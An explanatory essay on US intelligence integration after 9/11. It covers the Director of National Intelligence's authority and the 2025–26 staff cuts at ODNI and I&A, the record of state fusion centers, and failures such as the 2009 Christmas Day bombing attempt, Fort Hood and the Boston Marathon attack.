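By August 2010 the post already had its fourth holder. John Negroponte, the first, left after less than two years to become deputy secretary of state. His successor, Michael McConnell, said in April 2007 that he lacked the authority to lead the intelligence community. He pointed out that every agency except the CIA was part of a department run by someone else.

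McConnell also conceded that his powers were stronger than a DCI's and that the intelligence community's leaders had not issued guidance explaining those powers. The House Intelligence Committee was disappointed that he had not taken "a more directive role". It complained that he still could not set requirements for important skills such as foreign languages, even though Congress had given him the most authority over common standards. The Senate committee was more sympathetic and proposed giving him new powers.

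Richard Shelby had made both complaints about George Tenet in 2002, and the new law had not settled the matter. McConnell was right that determination could not make the head of the NSA his direct subordinate. But he could have explained his existing powers much earlier without the Pentagon's permission.

Bush addressed part of the problem in 2008 by revising the executive order that governs the intelligence agencies. The revision clarified the DNI's authority and gave him more say in hiring and removing senior officials. In 2010 Congress let the DNI investigate failures at individual agencies and gave him more control over expensive new systems whose costs had grown sharply.

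The DNI still had limited power over the Pentagon. Dennis Blair, the third DNI, promised the Senate in 2009 that he would use his authority to the fullest, but announced his resignation the next year. Some observers concluded that the post did not give him enough power to do the job. His replacement, James Clapper, had run intelligence at the Defense Department and planned no "dramatic change". Even so, he hoped to submit the national intelligence budget separately from the Pentagon's, a step toward the separate appropriation the Commission had wanted. Members of the House objected, and as of late 2011 he had not done it.

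The Congressional Research Service concluded that the DNI had substantially more authority than a Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), but that his real power would depend partly on whether he used that authority and whether the president and Congress backed him. Events in 2025 and 2026 severely tested this conclusion.

### A growing office, then deep cuts

The Commission imagined the director with "a relatively small staff of several hundred people", but Congress allowed a larger one. A note in the U.S. Code authorizes 500 new positions in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and lets it borrow up to 150 people from elsewhere in the intelligence community. The office also took over the DCI's community management staff.

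The office later grew well beyond this. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, President Trump's DNI, announced a reorganization called "ODNI 2.0". In its *Fact Sheet* on the plan, her office said that it had lost more than 500 people since she arrived, nearly 30 percent of its staff, which implies that it started with about 1,700 or more. These figures are not quite comparable with the Commission's, because the Commission counted the NCTC separately from the director's own staff.

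Gabbard called the office "bloated" and said it had taken on work outside its mandate. She planned to shrink it by nearly 50 percent and save more than $700 million a year. The ODNI plan affected several of its parts:

- Gabbard scaled back centers for foreign influence operations, for weapons proliferation and biological threats, and for cyber threats, and moved their core functions to other parts of the office.
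- She eliminated a group that produced long-range forecasts and a council of outside advisers, accusing both of promoting partisan views.
- The National Intelligence University's programs would move to a Pentagon university.
- The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, would move to the office's main campus.

Gabbard's main argument for scaling back the three centers was that other staff, mostly at the National Intelligence Council, already followed the same subjects. The overlap might have been wasteful, but it might also have been useful if the centers' analysts sometimes noticed things the council missed. ODNI published no evidence either way. The Commission had specifically suggested a center for weapons proliferation, modeled on a joint military command.

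Closing units also accounted for only a small part of the promised $700 million in savings. ODNI expected to save about $46 million a year on the three centers and $40 million on the university, together roughly 12 percent of the total. Most of the rest would have to come from other measures, such as the broader staff cuts.

By June 2026 Gabbard had cut the staff by about 40 percent, according to the Reuters report *US intelligence employees brace for cuts under new director* (Banco, 2026). She had also formed a task force to root out what she considered politicization in the intelligence community, which started a turf war between her office and the CIA. She had fired two CIA officers who worked on the National Intelligence Council, and the CIA stopped contributing to some of the council's assessments. The DNI's job is to get the agencies to work together, but the CIA, the one agency with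 no cabinet secretary above it, was now withholding some of its cooperation.

Gabbard announced her resignation in May 2026, citing her husband's cancer. Trump chose Bill Pulte, a federal housing regulator with no intelligence experience, as acting director. The 2004 Act required DNI nominees to have "extensive national security expertise", but Pulte, as acting director, was not a nominee. Trump wanted him to shrink the office further. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had long favored downsizing it, "if not outright eliminating this bureaucracy".

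Pulte began cutting staff at once, removing roughly 50 career and political employees in less than a week (DiMolfetta, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, 2026). On July 28, hours before the Senate voted on a permanent director, he announced a 30 percent staff reduction. He called the fifth round of dismissals, then under way, "near final" but did not disclose how many people it affected (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

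A rough calculation suggests how small the office became. If Gabbard cut 40 percent of the staff and Pulte cut 30 percent of those who remained, the share left was:

0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

On that basis, an office of 1,700 people would have shrunk to about 700. The figure could be higher or lower, because Pulte may have measured his 30 percent from a different starting point. Even with the NCTC included, that would still be within the "several hundred" people the Commission had in mind. Whether the office could still do its job therefore depends less on its size than on which people left and whether the agencies still cooperated with those who stayed.

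### Jay Clayton's reversal and his new jobs

The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as DNI by 51 votes to 47, and he took office in August 2026. He had been the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The New York Times, Clayton wanted to return the office to its "traditional" work of coordinating the agencies. He disbanded a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files and stopped plans for a private dining room and a firing range. He also dismissed several officials and appointed a new chief operating officer.

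In November Clayton began asking some former staff to return. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) quotes NBC News as reporting that he was focusing on staff on loan from other agencies, whom his predecessors had sent back. They were probably the easiest to recover because they had returned to jobs in the intelligence community. Employees who had lost permanent positions may have found work elsewhere. The reports do not give the number who returned, so it is too early to say how much of the loss he can reverse.

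While Clayton was rebuilding the office, Trump gave him work well outside it. On October 4 he named Clayton the White House's "czar" for artificial intelligence, which the administration calls "super intelligence". According to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), Clayton would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. The force's other members included the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief. DiMolfetta noted in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) that the role would cover broad domestic technology and economic policy.

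Lotz and Curi (2026), in *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, reported that Trump had been warming to Clayton, who took the security threats from AI seriously. At his confirmation hearing, Clayton had called AI "not only an opportunity but a threat". He also opposed a pause in American AI development. As AI czar, he did not get broad powers over AI companies, because Congress had not passed a general law on AI. He coordinated agencies that answered to other people, as he had as DNI.

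On November 23, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that Clayton would also be acting national cyber director. He would lead the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, with advice from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, until the Senate confirmed her to the job. The appointment followed a series of technology outages, which officials said were not a coordinated attack. Clayton had already been working closely with the cyber office and the NSA through his AI role.

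Between June and November 2026, the office lost a large part of its remaining staff and began asking some of them to return, while its director took on two more jobs. Trump did not need a new law for any of this. The DNI has no major agency of his own, so he has depended heavily on the president. Trump could shrink the office when he thought it was unnecessary and expand its director's responsibilities when he trusted the person in the job. A coordinator is therefore easier to reverse than a merger like Homeland Security, but a coordinator's influence can also grow without Congress debating whether it should.

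The AI and cyber posts also gave Clayton personally a role inside the White House, which the 2004 Act had denied his office. The Act prohibits the DNI from running another intelligence agency, but neither post involves running one. The posts may help him get the president's attention when agencies disagree, but they will also leave him less time for his work as DNI. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission complained that the DCI had at least three jobs, that no recent DCI had done them all effectively, and that management of the intelligence community usually suffered.

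## What do fusion centers do, and what have they produced?

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates federal agencies, but local police officers are the officials most likely to come across a terrorist by chance in the United States. In April 2001 an Oklahoma state trooper stopped Nawaf al Hazmi for speeding, gave him a ticket and let him go. The records available to the trooper didn't connect Hazmi with al-Qaeda, although the CIA had known about him for more than a year. States and cities opened fusion centers to pass federal warnings to officers like this one and to pass what the officers saw to federal agencies.

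The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) dates fusion centers to 2003, before the 9/11 Commission published its report in July 2004. The article still credits the Commission with the idea, as others often do. President Bush approved a national network in 2006, according to the West Virginia Fusion Center.

### Federal help without federal command

State and local governments own and operate the centers, and governors designate the ones in their states, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Fusion Center Locations and Contact Information*. A "primary" center usually covers a whole state and gets priority for federal resources, while the others cover large urban areas. The federal government provides staff, training, security clearances, connections to federal systems, and grants, according to the department's *National Network of Fusion Centers*.

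In 2018, state and local agencies supplied about 99 percent of fusion center staff, and police ran about three-quarters of the centers. Firefighters, other emergency workers and some representatives of private companies also take part, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute critical of the centers.

The members of a fusion center therefore share data and a workplace, but they have no common superior. The secretary of homeland security can send a center money and analysts, or withhold them, but can't order a state's analysts to write better reports or drop an inquiry.

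### From a patrol car to a federal database

Much of the centers' counterterrorism work is handling suspicious activity reports. An officer might file one after finding a man filming the locked gates of a reservoir at night.

1. The officer writes a report, and a supervisor checks it.
2. The police department sends the report to the fusion center. An analyst there compares it with a national list of behaviors that can precede an attack, such as testing security or stealing uniforms, and searches for earlier reports on the same man or vehicle.
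3. If the analyst thinks the behavior could reasonably indicate planning for terrorism, the center enters the report in a national database linked to the FBI's eGuardian system. If not, the police can still treat it as an ordinary crime.
4. A Joint Terrorism Task Force, a team of FBI agents and local police, decides whether to investigate.
5. The FBI records the result, and the center can pass it back to the police. Centers in other states can also find the report and compare it with incidents of their own.

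The test in step 3 is easier to meet than "reasonable suspicion", which federal rules require before police enter someone in a federally funded criminal intelligence database. A low threshold helps catch early signs of a plot, but it also lets in a lot of innocent behavior because plotters are so rare.

Information also reaches Washington through officers whom the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis (I&A) places in the centers. These officers turn local information into intelligence for the federal government (DHS Office of Health Security and NACCHO, *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security*, 2026). They send drafts to headquarters, where reviewers decide whether to publish them to other agencies.

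### The Senate reads 610 drafts

The harshest official assessment of the centers, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, examined these drafts. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published it in October 2012 after a two-year bipartisan inquiry. The subcommittee's staff read every draft from the thirteen months beginning in April 2009 and looked at how several centers had spent federal grants.

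| What the investigators counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Drafts they read | 610 |
| Drafts that headquarters canceled | 188 (31 percent) |
| Unclassified reports that headquarters published | 386 |
| Published unclassified reports with some connection to terrorism | 94 |
| Terrorism reports that appeared to duplicate a faster FBI process | 27 |

The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. Many of the published reports were about drug trafficking, people smuggling and other crimes. Headquarters had canceled drafts because they contained nothing useful or might violate rules protecting civil liberties. The high share of cancellations reflects badly on the officers, some of whom had received only a week of training, but it also means that reviewers were catching many bad reports.

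The department did not know how much it had spent on fusion centers, and its estimates for 2003 to 2011 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Most of the money went to the states in broad homeland security grants, and the department did not track how much of it they gave to the centers. State and local governments also spent their own money on them, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*.

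Some of the spending had little obvious connection with terrorism. San Diego's center bought 55 flat-screen televisions and told Senate investigators they were for "open-source monitoring", by which it meant watching the news. The department also lacked an accurate list of centers. In an early description of the network, Security Magazine counted 72, including one in every state, but the investigators found that the centers the department recognized in Wyoming and Philadelphia did not exist.

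### Objections and later reviews

The department called the Senate report outdated and inaccurate, and complained that the investigators had focused on what the centers produced and ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee also rejected the report and praised the centers for a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

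Some of this criticism is fair. The newest drafts were about two and a half years old when the report came out. The investigators also focused on reports by federal officers, so their count leaves out most of what local analysts wrote for local police. The investigators acknowledged that the centers might be useful against ordinary crime and in disasters.

But the critics still lacked an example of a plot that a center had uncovered. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials credited the centers with helping to uncover Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. British intelligence had helped to uncover that plot. A center may well have helped the FBI once it was investigating Zazi, but that is a smaller achievement than discovering him.

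PolitiFact considered the Senate inquiry while checking a presidential promise to share more intelligence with local police. It gave weight to the inquiry because it was long, independent and bipartisan, but thought the strength of the objections made sweeping conclusions difficult. It judged that the government had increased sharing, but had serious questions about whether the sharing worked.

Later reviews were more favorable. In the Congress that began in 2017, the majority staff of the House Homeland Security Committee described the centers as the connection between front-line police and the intelligence community. The *2019 Fusion Centers Assessment Summary of Findings* reported 2,119 analytic products for wide distribution, up 17 percent from the year before, and 2,728 updates on current situations, up 42 percent. The centers also produced 42 items to support particular cases, and 86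 percent of key customers considered the centers' products timely.

These figures suggest that the centers had become busier and that their customers were mostly satisfied. They do not refute the Senate's main criticism, because a center can publish more bulletins every year without finding a plot.

### All crimes, all hazards

The federal government first promoted the centers as a way to share counterterrorism information, but they soon expanded to cover "any crimes or hazards", in the Brennan Center's words. Local ownership helps explain the expansion, since most states have few terrorist plots to investigate in any year, while the police chiefs who lend analysts to a center need help every day with drugs, robberies and missing people. Criminal Legal News' *Understanding Fusion Centers* argues that this is why the centers have remained mainly crime-fighting tools.

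The centers are still taking on new kinds of work. In a 2026 memo, the department's health office and an association of local health officials encouraged health departments to work with the centers.

There is a practical case for the wider mission. Analysts who handled only terrorism would often have little to do, and officers who call a center about burglaries are more likely to think of it when they see something stranger. But Congress and the public accepted extensive data sharing as a defense against another September 11, and police can now use it for much more ordinary purposes. Criminal Legal News adds that some people with access to the pooled data work outside government and may not have to follow the same safeguards.

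### Mosques, protests and deportations

Official records show that officers wrote reports on lawful religious activity. According to Security Magazine, the Senate investigation cited a report on a Muslim group's list of recommended books and others on Americans who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. Reviewers withheld drafts that raised civil liberties concerns, but the department stored them indefinitely. According to the ACLU's *Intelligence Effort Named Citizens, Not Terrorists*, the subcommittee concluded that storing them this way violated the Privacy Act and the department's own policies.

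Court records show how little it can take to become the subject of a suspicious activity report. In *Gill v. Department of Justice*, five men challenged the national standard for these reports. Wiley Gill, a convert to Islam, was reported after a police officer saw what looked like a flight simulator game on his computer. Khaled Ibrahim was reported for trying to buy computers in bulk. A federal appeals court upheld the standard in 2019, ruling that the government had adopted it properly and had good enough reasons for it. The court did not decide whether the reports violated the men's constitutional rights.

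In June 2020 activists published the "BlueLeaks" files, which hackers had taken from a company that hosted websites for fusion centers and police. The files show that Northern California's center, which was built to detect terrorism, routinely sent lists of planned protests to police after the murder of George Floyd. The lists do not prove that anyone wanted to suppress the protests, because police have ordinary reasons to know where a crowd will gather.

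Critics sometimes claim more than their evidence shows. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, quotes a February 2019 message in which an ICE agent at Colorado's center wrote "Good hunting!" The group argues that states with "sanctuary" laws, which limit police help with deportations, "actively sabotage" those laws by taking part in fusion centers. The message shows only that an ICE agent worked at the center and how the agent wrote to colleagues. Showing sabotage across the network would require data on how often the centers gave ICE information that state law barred police from sharing.

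I&A, a federal office, has also done things that are easily blamed on the centers. Nextgov/FCW's *House panel approves slate of DHS intelligence reform bills* (2026) reports that I&A analysts collected intelligence on journalists and demonstrators during the 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon, and that a top official lost his post. Oregon's fusion center did not run that operation.

Pooled information is also valuable to hackers. Six years after BlueLeaks, *Hackers breached DHS information-sharing network, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a breach of the Homeland Security Information Network. Government agencies, foreign partners and companies use the network to share sensitive but unclassified information.

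### Cuts to the office behind the centers

The network has grown to 80 centers by the Brennan Center's count, but its main federal partner, I&A, has shrunk. I&A is the only part of the intelligence community with a legal duty to deliver intelligence to state and local governments. It had about 1,000 employees in early 2025. That summer the department planned to keep only about 275, saying it wanted to remove redundant jobs and "non-critical programs", according to KVIA.

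Government Executive (2025) reported that the department wanted to send about 80 of the remaining employees to fusion centers, roughly one for each. These employees would have had far fewer colleagues in Washington to review their reports or compare them with reports from other states.

Four law enforcement groups, including the National Fusion Center Association, wrote to Secretary Kristi Noem to warn against the cuts, according to *Law enforcement groups sound alarm over potential DHS intel rollback* (Barr, 2025). The association's president, Mike Sena, told Congress that any reduction in I&A's field staff would harm the "critical information flow" needed to identify threats, CBS News reported. The association represents the centers that these staff help, so it had an interest in keeping them. But police chiefs and sheriffs could have used their influence in Washington on other issues,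 so their choice to use it to defend I&A is some evidence that they found the office useful.

The department paused the plan within days, after Jewish community groups also protested, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS intelligence office halts staff cuts after stakeholder backlash* (2025). It then reduced the staff more gradually. In September it offered employees deferred resignation and other ways to leave voluntarily, as Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Intelligence Analysts Shown the Door in Trump Overhaul* (2025) reported.

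An anonymous source told Nextgov/FCW that I&A had about 550 full-time employees by May 2026, which implies a loss of about 450. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, puts the loss at 300, based on an I&A briefing that same month. The two figures may count different kinds of staff or start from different dates. By either figure, the office lost a large part of its workforce, though much less than the department had first planned.

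Money for local security has also become less reliable. Senate Democrats counted almost $1 billion in national security and public safety grants that the administration had paused, canceled or politicized. This total covers far more than fusion centers, so it does not measure how much the centers lost.

The administration also wants to combine I&A with several of the department's management offices into a single unit under the secretary. The Senate Democrats warn that this would make it easier to politicize the office's intelligence. They also think that without the same rank as the heads of agencies such as ICE, the head of I&A would find it harder to set standards for those agencies' intelligence staff.

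Members of Congress from both parties have different plans. In May 2026 a House subcommittee approved seven bipartisan bills on I&A, including one to focus it on exchanging intelligence with state and local governments, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Counterterrorism Subcommittee Advances Bipartisan Legislation Refocusing DHS’s Office of Intelligence & Analysis* (2026). The subcommittee's chairman, August Pfluger, introduced another bill in March that would give the department two years to change I&A from a headquarters-based organization to a field-based one. In 2025 the House Intelligence Committee privately considered a harsher measure that would have barred I&A from collecting or analyzing intelligence and left it to distribute other agencies' work.

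Sena told Congress in February 2026 that the centers were short of federal staff. A field-based office would address that complaint, but it would not by itself improve the quality of the centers' reports. The GAO found in 2025 that I&A had no process for identifying experts elsewhere in the department who could review its products, and analysts said this had caused errors. I&A completed a list of such experts in June 2025, shortly before the department announced its plan to cut most of the staff.

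The states own the fusion centers, so the federal government cannot close them by shrinking I&A. A state can keep its analysts and still send suspicious activity reports to the FBI. But with fewer federal officers in the centers, local police would find it harder to learn what the intelligence agencies know, which was the problem when the Oklahoma trooper stopped Hazmi.

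## Did integration make attacks easier to catch?

The Senate's investigators found no plot that a fusion center had uncovered, but fusion centers were only one part of the reforms. It is hard to tell whether the new system as a whole catches attacks that the old one would have missed. Large attacks are rare, and we can't observe what would have happened if the United States had kept its agencies apart after 2001. As with the Department of Homeland Security, it is also hard to separate the effect of the reforms from the effects of the wars, the extra money, the stronger cockpit doors and the longer watchlists.

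The threat also changed. Byman (2026) writes in *Misunderstanding 9/11* that the United States increasingly faced lone attackers who were inspired by jihadist groups but took no orders from them. Such attackers leave fewer messages to intercept, so the agencies' success rate could fall even as their methods improve.

### Twenty-five quiet years

Supporters of the reforms usually begin with the record since 2001, which Byman, a terrorism scholar, calls impressive. He says the United States has prevented another mass-casualty jihadist attack at home, and al-Qaeda's core organization has not struck in the United States or Europe for over a decade. He must mean attacks closer to the scale of September 11, because he also discusses the gunman who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016.

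How much this record proves depends on how often such attacks would have happened without integration. If they come at random, once every T years on average, and defenses never improve, the chance of 25 years without one is e^(−25/T).

| Average gap between attacks (T) | Chance of 25 quiet years by luck alone |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 8% |
| 25 years | 37% |
| 50 years | 61% |
| 100 years | 78% |

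Someone who expected an attack on the scale of September 11 every ten years should conclude from a quarter-century without one that something has probably improved. But Byman also argues that September 11 was exceptional and that experts wrongly took it as a sign of worse to come. If he is right, such attacks are rare, and a quarter-century without one was likely even if defenses hadn't improved. That makes the record weaker evidence that the defenses worked.

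Bin Laden hoped until his death in 2011 to repeat the attacks, as Brookings notes from Peter Bergen's biography of him, so a loss of interest doesn't explain why al-Qaeda never did. The war in Afghanistan or reinforced cockpit doors could have prevented a repeat as easily as the creation of the Director of National Intelligence.

Counting foiled plots doesn't show whether attacks became easier to catch, because nobody knows how many plots there were. If the agencies stop 20 plots out of 25 in one decade and 30 out of 60 in the next, the number of successes rises by half while the success rate falls from 80 to 50 percent. The National Counterterrorism Center's own review of 2009 reported that successful attacks, disrupted plots and arrests of Sunni extremists in the United States had reached their most significant level since 2001. That total combines the agencies' successes with their failures,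 so it doesn't show whether they were stopping a larger share of plots.

Better evidence comes from tracing information through individual cases to see whether a warning passed between agencies that would not have shared it in 2001, and whether anyone then acted on it. The reasons later attacks succeeded are also evidence. If integration worked, barriers between agencies should explain fewer of these failures, and the rest should have other causes, such as overload, unclear responsibility or unwillingness to act.

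### A warning that reached the right people

The best-known success of this kind was stopping Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, described the American side of the case in 2014. The NSA was monitoring an e-mail address that an al-Qaeda courier used in Pakistan, and it saw messages from someone in the United States who urgently wanted advice on making explosives. The NSA passed the messages to the FBI, which identified Zazi near Denver and followed him to New York.

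Here a foreign intelligence agency found a man inside the country and told the domestic agency, which assigned people to follow him at once. The information about Mihdhar had failed to get through in this way. But the content of the warning also helped, because a request for help with explosives is more alarming than a visa in a passport. Even the old agencies had moved quickly when they were alarmed, as they did at the end of 1999.

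Brookings makes a broader case for improvement. It says the early reorganizations, which many people thought beside the point, spread the habit of sharing information, even to border agents, visa officers and flight attendants. It also credits the "multi-layered system", in which the country no longer depends on one intelligence body. This favors having several guardians who talk to each other, but offers little support for a full merger.

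Assessments at the 25th anniversary were similarly favorable but guarded. In *25 years after 9/11, spy agencies face old lessons and new threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former intelligence officials say the country is better equipped to disrupt plots but still struggling with the costs. The Washington Institute's *Twenty-Five Years After Sept. 11, We're Losing Sight of the Threat* (2026) judges the country safer from catastrophic terrorism but warns that new technologies, weaker foreign partnerships and allied withdrawals from Africa are creating blind spots.

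Bruce Hoffman, who doubts that September 11 was fundamentally an intelligence failure, argued in City Journal's *The Shifting Landscape of Islamist Terror Since 2001* (2026) that the United States has succeeded in protecting itself but has not defeated the movement behind the attacks. He also warned in testimony to Congress against treating the lack of another catastrophic strike as proof that the security system is infallible. The attempted bombing of December 25, 2009 came very close to being such a strike.

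### Christmas Day 2009

Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), the network's branch in Yemen, sent Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, to bomb Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam to Detroit. He boarded with a nonmetallic bomb containing PETN, a powerful explosive, hidden in his clothing. He tried to set it off as the plane descended, but it caught fire instead of exploding, and passengers and crew restrained him.

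American agencies had received two kinds of information about him. The first came from his father, who told officers at the US embassy in Abuja on November 18 that he feared his son had come under the influence of extremists and was in Yemen. The Intelligence Community Review Panel, led by a former deputy head of the CIA, adds in its *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) that the father supplied copies of his son's passports. He did not call his son a terrorist or name any of the extremists.

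The second kind came from intelligence on AQAP and included fragments about the group's plans and about a Nigerian associate of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born cleric in Yemen who helped plan AQAP's attacks. One report contained part of the associate's name and biographical details that matched what the father had said. Together, the two kinds of information would have given officials a full name, a passport and a connection to al-Qaeda.

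Several officials handled the father's warning, and the way each did so shows how a case can move through many offices without anyone investigating it:

1. The State Department searched for a US visa, but someone had left a letter out of Abdulmutallab's name. The software did not allow for spelling mistakes, so the search missed his valid visa.
2. The CIA checked his name in a system that held only its own messages and found nothing. It also drafted an intelligence report on the meeting with his father but did not send it to other agencies until after the attack.
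3. The embassy recommended putting him on the No Fly list. Officials at CIA headquarters and the NCTC decided that the evidence was too weak for any watchlist.
4. The NCTC put his name in its general database of people with possible terrorist connections. Its watchlisting staff normally processed what other agencies sent and did not look for more.

The panel found that the watchlisting staff at each stage thought somebody else had done the real research. The CIA's watchlisting officers assumed that its regional officers had searched the files. The NCTC relied on the agency that submitted the name. The Terrorist Screening Center, which made the final decision, relied on the information it received. The panel wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before this happened again.

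Airport security did not make up for the mistake. Screeners in Amsterdam X-rayed his hand luggage and sent him through a metal detector, which could not detect the explosive. American border officers had checked the passenger list and planned to question him, but only after he landed in Detroit.

### Was it really not a sharing failure?

The White House (2010) said in a summary of its review that the problems were different from those of 2001. Analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could see all the important information, so information sharing did "not appear to have contributed" to the failure. Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the 9/11 Commission, agreed. They told a Senate committee that the failure lay in analysis and that strengthening it was the most urgent task (ASIS, *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs*, 2010).

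The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) complicates the answer. It lists fourteen points of failure, which fall roughly into five groups.

| Kind of failure | What happened | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Visa and watchlist decisions | The State Department did not revoke the visa; Abdulmutallab was on no watchlist; the NSA did not nominate a man it could only partly identify | 3 |
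| Reports that did not reach people | The CIA did not give one report to all its own offices and held another until after the attack; an FBI analyst could not open reports in the FBI's systems | 3 |
| Searches that were too narrow | A CIA regional division, the CIA's counterterrorism center and the NCTC's watchlisting office all missed reports they could have found | 3 |
| Reports that analysts did not connect | Analysts at the CIA's counterterrorism center, the NCTC and elsewhere failed to link reports; some also failed to make sure that others received them | 3 |
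| Collection and priorities | The NSA did not pursue some chances to learn more; analysts concentrated on threats inside Yemen | 2 |

Some information did fail to reach people who needed it. The CIA office handling the father's warning never received the report connecting his son with Aulaqi, partly because of a routing error. But most of these obstacles were inside agencies. The FBI analyst, for example, could not open the reports because her computer profile was misconfigured. The clearest barrier between agencies was the CIA's delay in sending out its own report. The committee thought that report might have let analysts elsewhere make the connection.

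Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, who had taken part in Congress's inquiry into September 11, rejected the claim that the 2009 failure was a new kind. They saw the same problems as before, poor search technology and no one in charge. Their second complaint has strong support. The full committee found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, although Congress had created the NCTC largely for that purpose. The NCTC told the committee that "no one entity" had sole responsibility for connecting the dots. Its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office there examined the rest.

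### Overload or ownership?

Analysts struggled with the volume of information. KPBS (2010) reported that more than 30 agencies and networks sent names to the NCTC, where only dozens of staff had to process thousands a day. The center's analysts had access to more than 28 separate databases, most of which required their own login. They could not ask a computer to list everyone with possible connections to AQAP and a passport or visa to enter the United States. They had to run separate searches and remember what they had seen.

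For this reason, the Intelligence Community Review Panel thought "connect the dots" trivialized the work and preferred Wohlstetter's description of signals buried in noise. The Senate committee also acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, since officials had told it that these reports were among thousands and other threats had seemed more pressing.

But overload does not fully explain the failure. The panel believed that a search for terms such as "Umar Farouk" and "Nigeria" would have reduced the reports to a manageable number. Once the father had supplied a name, someone responsible for the case would have had a reason to make that search, but nobody was responsible for it. The White House likewise concluded that no part of the counterterrorism community had taken responsibility for the threat and for making sure that agencies followed every lead.

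This failure also happened despite deliberate redundancy. The CIA and the NCTC both had authority to analyze terrorism from all sources, and the White House said their overlap should have provided an extra layer of protection. But both were concentrating on attacks in Yemen, and a second team adds little if it focuses on the same threats as the first. The overlap may even have encouraged each to expect the other to follow up.

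Better analysis still might not have kept Abdulmutallab off the plane. The panel thought officials had enough intelligence to nominate him for the No Fly list but was less sure that the Terrorist Screening Center would have approved the nomination, because agencies interpreted the criteria differently. The State Department could more simply have revoked his visa. The Senate committee concluded that the department had the authority to do this on its own but had come to rely on the intelligence agencies' watchlist decisions. Because the lists had been joined, a mistaken decision affected every agency that relied on them.

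### Fort Hood: two task forces and one officer

Seven weeks before the airliner attack, Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people and wounded 32 at Fort Hood in Texas. He had been writing to Aulaqi, the same cleric.

*A Ticking Time Bomb* (Lieberman and Collins, 2011), the report of a Senate investigation, concluded that the FBI and the Defense Department together had enough information to detect Hasan's radicalization but failed to understand or act on it. A Joint Terrorism Task Force had noticed his first messages to Aulaqi and asked a second task force, in Washington, to look into them. The Washington team spent about four hours on them, according to the *Prepared Statement of Ranking Member Senator Susan M. Collins* for a hearing on the report. It relied on Army evaluations that described Hasan's interest in violent extremism as valuable research, and decided that the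 messages were part of his work.

The first task force thought this inquiry was "slim" but dropped the matter to avoid a bureaucratic confrontation. Neither task force took the dispute to FBI headquarters, and nobody told Hasan's commanders about the messages. His commanders knew, and the FBI did not, that an instructor and a colleague had each called him a "ticking time bomb". The Army had neither disciplined nor discharged him.

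The FBI had Hasan's messages and the Army had seen his behavior, and this division persisted even though the task forces existed to remove such barriers. Some task force members from outside the FBI lacked access to an important FBI database, which helps explain why nobody linked Hasan's first messages to his later ones. It was also unclear who was responsible for the case, so when the two task forces disagreed, nobody settled the matter. The Army's failure was different because its officers had the authority and the evidence to act against Hasan but did not use them.

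### Boston: a closed inquiry

On April 15, 2013, Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two bombs at the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. Russia had warned the FBI about Tamerlan two years earlier. The Joint Terrorism Task Force in Boston interviewed him and his parents, found no connection to terrorism and closed its inquiry within months. The FBI asked Russia for more information but did not receive it. Russia later sent a similar warning to the CIA, which had him added to the watchlist.

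Tamerlan Tsarnaev traveled to Russia in January 2012 and returned that July. His departure triggered an alert to a customs officer on the Boston task force, but the FBI did not reopen the case. Four inspectors general jointly reviewed the case in 2014 and found that the agencies had generally shared information and followed their procedures appropriately, given what they knew at the time. But they thought the FBI could have investigated further and that the travel should have prompted another look.

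The Boston case therefore provides little evidence that barriers between agencies were to blame. The strongest example is that local police commanders said the FBI had not told them about its earlier inquiry, though some of their officers worked on the task force. Telling them probably would not have changed much, because the FBI had already closed the case. The thin evidence in 2011 and the lack of a new assessment when Tamerlan traveled mattered more.

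### January 6: threats in public view

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. Many had discussed violence openly online. The GAO reported in 2023 that all ten federal agencies it examined had identified potential threats beforehand, but some did not fully process the information or share it.

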